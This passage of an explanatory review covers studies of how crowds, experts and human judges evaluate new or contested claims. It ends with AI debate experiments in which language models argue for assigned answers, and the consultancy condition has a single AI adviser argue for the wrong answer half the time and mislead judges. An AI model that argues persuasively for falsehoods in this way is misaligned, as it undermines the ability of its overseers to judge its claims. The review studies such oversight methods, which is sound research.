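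Allen and colleagues also compared political with non-political articles. A politically balanced crowd matched the fact-checkers about equally well on both, although the fact-checkers agreed less with one another about politics (a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.69). People who knew more about politics agreed more with the fact-checkers, whichever party they preferred, which supports the idea that knowledge makes evaluators more accurate rather than more partisan.

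Freshness could explain why Godel and colleagues got worse results, but their study also differed in using only unreliable sites and showing people whole articles. The gap between crowds and professionals in their study is also uncertain. Resnick and colleagues calculate that a score of 65% on 135 articles has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a difference such as 62% versus 69% could be due to chance.

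The best clue comes from articles that were rated both soon after publication and later. Resnick and colleagues had people rate 98 of the articles from unreliable sites that Godel's team had studied, but weeks or months after publication. This time, groups of 19 or more ordinary people predicted a fourth journalist's rating better than three journalists did. This suggests that crowds struggle most in the first few days, before reliable information spreads. But Resnick and colleagues also screened their raters more carefully and scored them differently, so the improvement may not be due to timing.

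| Study | Material | Age when judged | What counted as the truth | Did the crowd match it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roitero and colleagues | 60 COVID-19 statements | One to three months | PolitiFact's ratings | Roughly, but not level by level |
| Godel and colleagues | 135 articles from unreliable sites | Under three days | Most common answer among professionals | Less well than one professional did |
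| Allen and colleagues | 207 articles flagged by Facebook | Often months or years | Average of three fact-checkers | About as well as one fact-checker did |
| Resnick and colleagues | 368 articles, from the other two teams' collections | Weeks to months | One journalist's rating at a time | Better than three journalists did, after searching for evidence |

None of these studies tests a completely unfamiliar topic. A two-day-old article about the president is new, but readers already have opinions about the president. Such articles have the disadvantages of both familiar and new topics, because readers have a side to defend and little evidence to check. COVID-19 in early 2020 comes closer to a new topic, and the crowd did reasonably well on it using a search engine.

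### Does searching for evidence help?

Resnick and colleagues also tested whether people judge more fairly when they have to look for evidence. One group of raters only read the article. A second group had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. A third group reviewed links found by the searchers, including those most popular with liberals and with conservatives. For each article, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives in each group rated how misleading it was on a scale from 1 to 7.

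| | Only read the article | Searched for evidence | Reviewed others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberal and conservative averages, all articles | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Political articles from Allen's collection | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Non-political articles from Allen's collection | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Articles from Godel's collection | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Raters needed to match one journalist | 8 | 4 | 4 |
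| Raters needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 16 | More than 54 |

Searching increased agreement between liberals and conservatives, mostly on political articles. Prior opinions may matter less when people have other information to rely on. But searching made no difference to partisan agreement on the articles from Godel's collection.

Part of the benefit may come from who stayed in the study. The search task was harder, and only 28% of the people assigned to it passed the entry test, compared with 41% of those who only had to read. The searchers may therefore have been more careful or skilled to begin with.

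The study also can't show which side was more accurate. Liberals matched the journalists better than conservatives did in all three groups, but Resnick and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether liberals were right more often or the journalists shared liberals' leanings. Any study that treats professional opinion as the truth has this problem, and it is worst on contested topics, where people disagree about whether the professionals are neutral.

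Searching also helps only when there is evidence to find. Resnick and colleagues warn that it may be less helpful soon after publication, and on an unprecedented question there may be no independent evidence.

### Ratings of AI answers

Ratings of AI systems' answers can rarely be compared with a professional verdict. PRISM, the source of the earlier example about South Africa's president, is one of the few datasets that separate contested subjects from others. Kirk and colleagues (2024) built it by having 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to language models and rate their answers. Some conversations were on any subject the person chose, some on the person's values, and some on a controversial issue.

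This lets researchers compare people's preferences across the three kinds of conversation, but not their accuracy. People rated answers by how much they liked them, and many of their questions had no right answer. They also wrote their own questions, so two people who gave different scores had usually read different answers. Wider disagreement in the controversial conversations therefore wouldn't show that people had judged those answers less well.

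Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, compared people's labels for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness with those of three language models. The models agreed slightly more with some groups of annotators than with others, but those groups varied between datasets. Disagreement among the human annotators was by far the best predictor of whether a model would agree with a given annotator.

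That result is partly arithmetic, because if half the annotators call a comment toxic and half don't, a model can agree with only half of them whatever it answers. Brown and colleagues also compared annotators by gender, race and education, but not by politics. Their results suggest that models don't consistently agree with one of these groups more than the others, but they don't measure whether models judge contested topics correctly.

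Replacing people with models wouldn't remove the influence of instructions, either. Wessel and colleagues gave their definitions of bias to four language models, whose ratings generally shifted more than people's did. For political bias, changing the definition moved people's average rating by at most 0.19 points and GPT-4o's by 0.76.

### What agreement can hide

Agreement among annotators can be most misleading as a sign of quality when the claims are unfamiliar. The invented example below has four annotators, two from each political camp. The two contested claims favour camp A, and the two unfamiliar ones use confident technical language, which all four annotators take as a sign of truth.

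| Claim | Correct label | Camp A's labels | Camp B's labels | Pairs of annotators who agree | Correct labels given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested claim 1 | True | True, True | False, False | 2 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Contested claim 2 | False | True, True | False, False | 2 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Unfamiliar claim 1 | True | True, True | True, True | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Unfamiliar claim 2 | False | True, True | True, True | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 |

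The annotators are right half the time on both kinds of claim. But a developer who sees only the labels will notice a problem with the contested claims because the camps disagree, and may send those claims to a specialist, while the unfamiliar claims will look settled. More annotators with the same habit would only make the wrong label on the last claim look more certain.

Something similar may have happened to the people who reviewed other raters' links in Resnick and colleagues' study. They agreed with one another more than the searchers did, but large groups of them matched the journalists less well. The researchers suggest that seeing the same links may have led the reviewers to make the same mistakes. The searchers' mistakes varied more and partly cancelled out when the researchers averaged their ratings.

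People judging unfamiliar material can share a bias, and it isn't always toward believing what they read. Allen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people overwhelmingly distrusted news publishers they didn't know. A new publication with accurate reporting could therefore get low ratings from both liberals and conservatives, with no partisan split to reveal the mistake.

Unfamiliar material doesn't always produce agreement, however. Wessel and colleagues' annotators reopened the definitions of linguistic and context bias on about 21% of occasions, compared with 6.5% for gender and political bias, which suggests they found the first two less intuitive. Agreement on both was low (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.17). Agreement was highest for political bias (0.56) but lowest for gender bias (0.11), so familiarity alone doesn't explain the differences. People new to a subject will agree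 if they all rely on the same clue, but otherwise they may disagree widely.

Errors on contested claims can also go unnoticed. If all four annotators in the table belonged to camp A, they would agree that both contested claims were true, and their answers would give no sign that one was false. A company can guard against this by recruiting from both camps, as Allen and colleagues did when they formed politically balanced crowds. Balancing a crowd on a new subject is much harder, because nobody yet knows which beliefs or habits will cause errors.

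The usual safeguard is to include test items with known answers. Roitero and colleagues gave every worker one clearly true statement and one clearly false one, and rejected workers who rated the false one as truer. This check screens out careless workers, but a careful reader who trusts technical language would pass. To detect that misplaced trust, the test would need a false claim that sounds as convincing as the real material, written by someone who knows the subject well enough to be sure it is false.

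## How well experts judge new research and unprecedented questions

Most of the questions in the experiments so far were new only to the participants. In research, however, experts can judge an idea before anyone has tried it, and other researchers can then try it. Experts may have favourite methods, but political camps have rarely taken sides on a new algorithm. Their mistakes therefore give some idea of how well knowledgeable people judge when partisanship plays little part.

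### Research ideas before and after somebody tried them

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text and speech) to each propose one new way of prompting language models. An AI system wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in the same style so that the quality of the writing wouldn't reveal their origin. Seventy-nine researchers, some of whom had also written ideas, scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing which came from people.

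The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human writers' ideas (5.6 on average, compared with 4.8) and about as good overall (4.9, compared with 4.7). The human writers may not have submitted their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 came up with theirs on the spot.

The reviewers also agreed very little. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half's scores sorted those ideas the same way. They did so 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Agreement on the same measure was 66% and 72% at two AI conferences, where reviewers see finished papers with results.

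In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each to carry out. The AI had produced 24 of the ideas and people the other 19. Each project took about 100 hours. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the resulting papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

| Average score out of 10 | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | AI's ideas, before | AI's ideas, after |
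|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas led on every score before they were tested and trailed on every score afterwards, although the final differences are small enough to be due to chance. The reviewers' comments suggest that scores fell because people reading an untested idea often assumed the method would work. One wrote that it would be a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful". Reviewers of the finished papers could see when a method hadn't worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. One of the AI's ideas relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Another had excited reviewers by promising a study with native speakers of several languages, but the researcher who carried it out used ratings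 by a language model instead.

Part of the fall in the AI ideas' scores is probably luck, because scores that are unusually high by chance tend to be lower the next time. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had started at 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with an average of about 5.5 for the AI ideas in the full 2024 study. The human ideas they carried out had started slightly below the human average in that study. The AI ideas lost 1.8 points more than the human ideas on effectiveness, but the difference is about 1.1 when measured from the full study's averages.

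Within each group, the early overall scores barely predicted the later ones. The correlation was −0.09 for the AI's ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas. With so few ideas, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, and this much disagreement among reviewers would weaken any correlation.

The early reviewers' disagreements were mostly noise, which more reviewers would average out. But as a group they also overrated the AI's ideas more than people's ideas, and adding reviewers of the same kind would not have corrected that bias. No political belief was needed to produce it. Their overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) and barely with how feasible they thought it was (0.10), so an ambitious plan may have been enough to produce the bias.

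### Predicting results

Reviewers' scores are still opinions after the experiments are over. In two studies, experts instead predicted something with a definite answer. The result already existed, but the experts did not know it.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) used a test called BrainBench, in which the task is to choose between the real summary of a recent neuroscience paper and a version with a different main result. The 171 neuroscientists were right 63% of the time, and language models 81%. Experts did slightly better (66%) on the items closest to their own expertise. They were also right more often when they were more confident, so a developer could have used their confidence to help judge which answers to trust.

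Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, argue that BrainBench is too easy because even a small model can learn to spot the altered version more than 80% of the time, possibly because the changed result fits badly with the rest of the summary. In their own test, they gave experts descriptions of two competing methods, with the results removed, and asked which had done better on a set of standard tests. Five researchers who knew the topic judged each of the 45 pairs.

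By majority vote, the five experts picked the better method in 48.9% of the 45 pairs, about as often as they would have by guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is around 15 points, so the experts may have had some skill. Wen and colleagues also describe the pairs as a challenging selection.

Two other figures from the study look better than they are. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, but each expert's own vote counts towards that majority. If five people toss coins, the split is 5–0 in 2 cases out of 32, 4–1 in 10 and 3–2 in 20. The average share of people on the winning side is then

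(2 × 5 + 10 × 4 + 20 × 3) ÷ (32 × 5) = 69%

The experts' 75% agreement is therefore only slightly more than coin flips would produce. Wen and colleagues also report that the best expert on each topic was right 60% of the time, but they picked those experts by their scores on the same test. Each topic had about nine pairs, and if five people guess independently on nine pairs, the best of them will get about 69% right on average.

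The outcomes were somewhat predictable. A language model that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons correctly predicted 64% of the same 45 pairs and 77% of the full set of 1,585. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also reports that models can learn this kind of forecasting from past results. The descriptions seem to contain clues that experts miss or misuse. For example, Wen and colleagues found that mathematically complex methods that didn't work often misled experts.

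People normally learn from experience which clues to trust, but researchers get this feedback slowly, and only for the ideas that somebody tries. Knowing a field evidently doesn't guarantee good predictions about its next result, although neuroscientists did better than chance on the easier test.

### What a label can prove when there is no answer

For many pairs of research proposals, nobody will ever find out which would have led to better work, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests research judgement against expert preferences instead of a right answer. A language model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

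Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who hadn't taken part in the first researcher's discussion. The comparisons in this table are between proposals for the same question.

| Preferences included | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those with "strong" confidence | 59% | 68% |
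| Strong confidence and a gap of at least 2 points | – | 83% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped only when researchers felt strongly confident afterwards, which happened in fewer than one in five comparisons. The 83% figure is based on fewer than 20 comparisons.

In most of the final test's 92 pairs, the two proposals address different questions. Each pair has a label from one researcher who was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least 2 points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. The estimate combines scores from different people, who may use the scale differently, so Baig and colleagues think it is slightly too low. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals. Both figures describe clear cases that survived a filter for agreement, so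 agreement on two proposals picked at random would be much lower.

The agreement rate also doesn't show how often the researchers are right. Suppose two people agree on 77% of pairs, and one proposal in each pair really is better. Exactly one of them is right on the 23% where they disagree, but they could both be right or both be wrong on all of the other 77%, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 11.5% to 88.5%. If they were equally accurate and their mistakes were unrelated, it would be about 87%, but people who read the same papers and work in the same small field probably share some mistakes. All ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre.

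A TASTE label is good evidence of what some experienced researchers prefer after thinking about the proposals and discussing them. That is useful to a company that wants an AI system to stand in for those researchers. Fable 5, the best model that Baig and colleagues tested, matched the labels 60% of the time, so it would have been a poor substitute. But nobody has carried out the proposals, so we can't tell from the labels whether the researchers or the model would have picked the more productive one. Si and colleagues found that their reviewers' early scores hardly predicted the later ones, which is a reason for caution. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also calculated that the researchers who made the labels spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

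Recordings of the discussions show that prior beliefs affect how researchers judge even new proposals. The most common cause of disagreement (23% of cases) was different expectations, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Researchers can easily correct a misreading by talking, but they can't settle a difference in expectations until somebody does the experiment.

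### Grant reviewers inside and outside their own field

How well reviewers know a subject may also affect the direction of their mistakes. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested this during a real grant competition at an American medical school (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). They randomly assigned 15 proposals on hormone-related diseases to each of 142 medical researchers, who scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it. The researchers' fields ranged from the same diseases to unrelated parts of medicine. Boudreau and colleagues measured how far each proposal was from the reviewer's field by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the reviewer's publications.

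Reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own field. The most distant reviewers gave scores about 1 point higher than the closest ones, and because the assignment was random, the quality of the proposals can't explain the difference. The average score rose with distance, but the variation stayed the same. If distance had only made reviewers less sure, their scores would have varied more around the same average. In signal detection terms, the distant reviewers had a different response bias, regardless of how well they could tell strong proposals from weak ones.

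Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more flaws in work close to their own field. This resembles Edwards and Smith's model, in which people need objections in memory before they can scrutinise an argument. Unlike the people in that model, though, these reviewers had no obvious reason to dislike the conclusion. If people's objections come from what they know, the members of a panel new to a subject will all tend to be lenient.

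The most novel fifth of the proposals also got lower scores, although a little novelty raised them. Boudreau and colleagues defined novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature. They attribute the lower scores to experts misjudging unusual ideas by applying what they know about more ordinary ones. This finding is less secure than the one about distance, because nobody can assign novelty at random and the analysis covers only the 689 scores for proposals from within the university.

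This seems to conflict with the study of AI ideas, in which reviewers gave higher overall scores to ideas they considered novel. But they rated novelty themselves, and someone who likes an idea may rate it higher on everything. An odd prompting method that fails also wastes a few weeks of work, whereas a failed medical grant wastes a lot more.

Boudreau and colleagues couldn't observe how good any proposal was, so their study shows that a reviewer's verdict on new research depends on the reviewer's field, but not which reviewers were more accurate. The close experts may have been too harsh or the distant ones too generous, and very novel proposals may really be less likely to succeed.

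### Forecasts of events without a precedent

Experts who judge a research idea can later check their judgment against the results of an experiment. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has asked people whether AI will cause human extinction, a question nobody can check for decades.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people made forecasts, exchanged arguments and had incentives to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record on short-term questions, put it at 0.38%. Months of debate barely brought the two groups closer.

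For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with relatively extreme views on AI risk. The concerned group gave a median chance of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group 0.12%. The participants looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds, but they could expect one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 point. Neither group moved much towards the other.

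A modest piece of evidence can't settle the matter because the two groups start so far apart. The concerned group's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and the sceptics' 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 830. Under Bayes' rule, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't to reach the concerned group's starting point.

The participants had thought about AI risk before, but the event they were forecasting has never happened. People can evidently hold strong and opposite priors about such a question without similar cases to learn from and without dividing along party lines. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't settle who is right, because nobody knows how well that skill carries over to such a different event. Neither does expertise in AI, since people who already worry about AI may be more likely to study its risks.

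### New claims that a computer can check

Some unprecedented claims need much less judgement. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems.

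About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in which a small program accepts each step only if it follows from the earlier ones. Fatigue and opinions about the conclusion can affect a human reviewer, but they don't affect this check. If the program accepts the proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in the code is the one the paper claims to prove, but this is usually a far smaller job than checking the whole argument.

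Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. A sign error, which is a plus where there should be a minus or the reverse, can ruin a proof without making the text less convincing, so people who judge by general plausibility are likely to miss it. Three withdrawals out of 722 don't give an error rate, since a day is far too short to check the rest by hand. But someone who finds a mistake in a proof can point to it, without having to persuade a panel that the idea was unexciting.

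One of the results also contradicted what most experts believed. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method taught in schools takes about n² steps, and the best earlier method takes about n log n. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI published an algorithm that takes very slightly fewer steps. Mathematicians had widely believed this was impossible, as David Harvey explains in a 2026 note on the algorithm. Although the algorithm was unprecedented, it contradicted a strong prior belief, just as an unwelcome claim about gun control does.

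In an invented example, a mathematician is 95% sure that the old bound is the best possible, which puts the odds of a faster method at 1 to 19. A report of a faster method from the kind of source in the earlier example, which is equally likely to be always right or a coin-flipper, would triple those odds to 3 to 19, or a 14% chance. The mathematician would be reasonable to suspect the source. If the mathematician instead has a procedure that always accepts a correct proof and accepts a wrong one only once in 10,000 times, and it accepts the proof, the odds become 10,000 to 19, or a 99.8% chance. A reliable check can thus overcome a strong prior in one step, which the forecasters couldn't do with months of argument.

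A proof can't show that a result is worth having, though. Someone still has to decide which of the 372 problems matter and what to work on next. On questions like these, the researchers who wrote the TASTE labels agreed about as often as they would have by chance, until Baig and colleagues kept only their most confident answers.

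## Human judges in AI debate experiments

A computer can check a formal proof, but most claims need a human evaluator, who may know much less than the AI system that made them. Debate gives that evaluator a second AI system to point out mistakes in the first one's case. This should help as long as it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. Researchers can test whether debate helps by choosing questions with known answers and keeping those answers from the judges.

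### How debate and consultancy work

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used hard reading-comprehension questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the whole story, about 28,000 characters on average, but the judge could not. Each debate went like this:

1. The judge reads the question and two possible answers, one of them right, and says how likely each is.
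2. Both debaters write opening statements for their assigned answers without seeing each other's.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, and the debaters reply in turn. A turn can contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story, which the software marks as genuine.
4. After each round, the judge gives new probabilities and either ends the debate or pays a small penalty for another round.

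In consultancy, the judge talks to a single adviser, who gets twice as much space per turn and has a 50% chance of being assigned to argue for the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which may reward a system for merely sounding truthful.

Judges earned a score that rewarded honest probabilities:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

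Here p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer, and t is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. A judge who asked for two extra rounds and finished 90% sure scored −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong, so the scoring heavily penalized confident mistakes. A judge who said 50% and asked for no extra rounds always scored −1.

When the debaters and consultants were people, mostly from a university debating team, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Their average scores were −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultancies, so judges in consultancies would have scored better by answering 50% every time. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were about equally accurate after debates (78%) and consultancies (80%), partly because GPT-4 was bad at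 defending wrong answers.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate between AI models clearly helped human judges. They had a newer version of GPT-4 write 16 drafts of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who read a finished transcript. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters raised the judges' accuracy and more persuasive consultants lowered it.

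Khan and colleagues also used verified quotations, and they warn that their results depend on these quotations. Without them, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

The judges had not read the stories being debated, so they usually started with no opinion about the answer. In Michael and colleagues' data, judges began 91% of debates between 45% and 55% sure of each answer. These experiments therefore show what debate can do for an evaluator who has no prior belief and can see some trustworthy evidence. Michael and colleagues list judges with strong, inaccurate priors among the problems researchers still have to test.

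### COVID-19 claims and judges who had taken sides

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) came close to running that test in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19, a partisan subject almost from the start, and selected 68 of them. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics, whom the researchers defined as believing that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

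The judges decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific articles. The language model GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, in three rounds with questions from the judge. It could cite real web pages, including pages of misinformation, and the judges had to rely on its account of those pages. Each method had 448 sessions.

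| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The two camps began with almost the same accuracy, even though one of them rejected the scientific consensus, because the claims were much more specific than the beliefs that defined the camps. For example, one claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. This is true, but someone who strongly believes in masks might reject it, and a sceptic might accept it for the wrong reason.

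Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues highlight a gain of 15.2 points for mainstream judges, but that figure compares accuracy after debate (71.1%) with accuracy after consultancy (55.9%). About half of the difference arises because consultancy lowered their accuracy. The equivalent figure for sceptics is 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

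The consultancy results are more puzzling. Rahman and colleagues write that judges often resisted a consultant who disagreed with them, but the paper's own counts show that judges switched to the consultant's side in about 60% of those sessions. The table below, calculated from the same counts, shows how often judges finished on the consultant's side.

| Judges | When the consultant was right | When the consultant was wrong |
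|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 86% | 71% |
| Sceptical | 82% | 53% |

Mainstream judges were easier to mislead. Perhaps people who trust official advice on COVID-19 are also more likely to trust an adviser that cites evidence, while sceptics distrust both. That would be a response bias towards believing the adviser rather than towards their own side. However, after Rahman and colleagues accounted for each person judging several claims, the difference between the two groups' accuracy under consultancy could have been due to chance (p = 0.11).

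Judges' initial confidence seems to have mattered more than their camp. In debates, judges corrected 61.5% of their wrong answers when they started with low confidence (40 or less out of 100), 50% when they started with moderate confidence, and 33.3% when they started with high confidence (70 or more). The 61.5% figure is rough because the published percentages imply only about 26 wrong answers in the low-confidence group. This pattern would be expected if firm prior beliefs make people harder to correct, but it would also appear if everyone followed Bayes' rule.

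Debate also improved calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy, in which judges talked to a single adviser. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, better than judges did after consultancy.

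The comparison with consultancy has a serious weakness because the debate judges were a more careful group with more practice. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These differences don't explain the rise from 63.2% to 70.1%, since both figures come from the same sessions, but less careful judges might have gained less.

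### Ten developments most people know little about

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, set out to study questions that have a right answer but on which people have only weak prior beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including mirror life, nuclear fusion and lab-grown models of embryos, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements about each, with one true statement in every pair. Each of the 507 participants judged one topic.

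Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements, each consistent with one of the general ones. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, restricting an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then gave up on the idea.

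The language model Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three rounds of up to 100 words per turn. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Judges read the finished transcript and could not look anything up. Someone who had heard of Concorde could easily settle this dispute, so background knowledge still helped on a topic that was supposed to be unfamiliar.

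The table divides the judges by whether they started with the right general belief. It covers the 92 judges who read a debate and then answered the same specific question again, and the 80 who talked to a consultant.

| General belief at the start | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 61.7% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
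| Wrong | 20.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| All | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Newcomers with the wrong general belief chose the right specific statement only 20% of the time before the debate, much less often than if they had guessed. They could have made this mistake without having heard any arguments about supersonic aviation policy, because someone who assumes that supersonic airliners never flew can reasonably infer that there was no market to restrict. A single mistaken assumption can therefore consistently bias people on a subject they have hardly thought about.

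The gain from debate is fairly convincing. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. If those 23 people had switched at random, only 13 or 14 of them would have moved to the right answer. The advantage over consultancy is less certain. Before anyone had read an argument, the debate group was 10 points behind the consultancy group. It finished 9 points ahead, but with groups this small, that gap could be due to chance.

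Consultancy increased judges' confidence the most, from 57 to 73 out of 100 on average, although their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised confidence from 58 to 68. Judges who were more confident after a debate were somewhat more likely to be right. Of all those who had read a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61% were right, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. A developer who kept only these more confident answers would have 28% of the total.

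Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes people's answers to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one about the same development. After the debate on American policy, for example, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the questions before the debate and 58.4% on the related questions after it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. It may, but the margin of error on the second figure runs from 49% to 67%, so the true accuracy could be no better than guessing.

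### Why the two results are hard to compare

After debate, judges were right 70.1% of the time about COVID-19 and 57.6% of the time about the little-known developments. This 12.5-point gap does not isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, because how often judges were right before the debate also differed. Carro and colleagues kept starting accuracy low by recruiting roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs and removing some responses at random where one group was too large. Rahman and colleagues balanced mainstream and sceptical judges, but both groups started out right more often than not.

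A fairer comparison separates judges who started with the right specific answer from those who started with the wrong one. These figures are calculated from the published results.

| Study and method | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
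| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Final accuracy then depends on where judges start:

final accuracy = (share who start right × share of those who stay right) + (share who start wrong × share of those who are corrected)

For Carro and colleagues' debates, this gives 0.413 × 0.895 + 0.587 × 0.352 = 57.6%. If their judges had started out right as often as Rahman and colleagues' judges, but still changed their minds at the same rates, the result would be 0.632 × 0.895 + 0.368 × 0.352 = 69.5%. That is almost the same as the 70.1% for COVID-19, so the different starting points can account for nearly the whole gap.

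The two studies therefore provide no good evidence that judges of debates do worse on unfamiliar topics than on familiar contested ones. They don't prove that debate works equally well on both, because the correction rate for the little-known developments comes from only 54 people and could easily be 10 points too high or too low.

In both studies, debate's advantage over consultancy was that fewer people abandoned a right answer. It corrected no more wrong answers than consultancy did. A consultant moves people towards the answer it argues for, which is wrong half the time. In a debate, people who are already right also hear their answer defended. Consultants talked 44% of initially correct judges out of their answers on the little-known developments, compared with 31% on COVID-19. People may be easier to mislead when they know little about a topic, but only 41 judges in Carro and colleagues'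 consultancy group started with the right answer, so the difference could be due to chance.

The studies also differ in ways that no calculation can remove:

- Rahman and colleagues' debaters were an older model with web pages to cite. Carro and colleagues used a newer one and gave it no sources.
- The COVID-19 judges could question the debaters, and most judged several claims. The other judges read one fixed transcript.
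- Experts had checked the COVID-19 claims. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements from sources they considered reliable, and no expert checked them. One of their true general statements is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which depends on what one counts as an organ.

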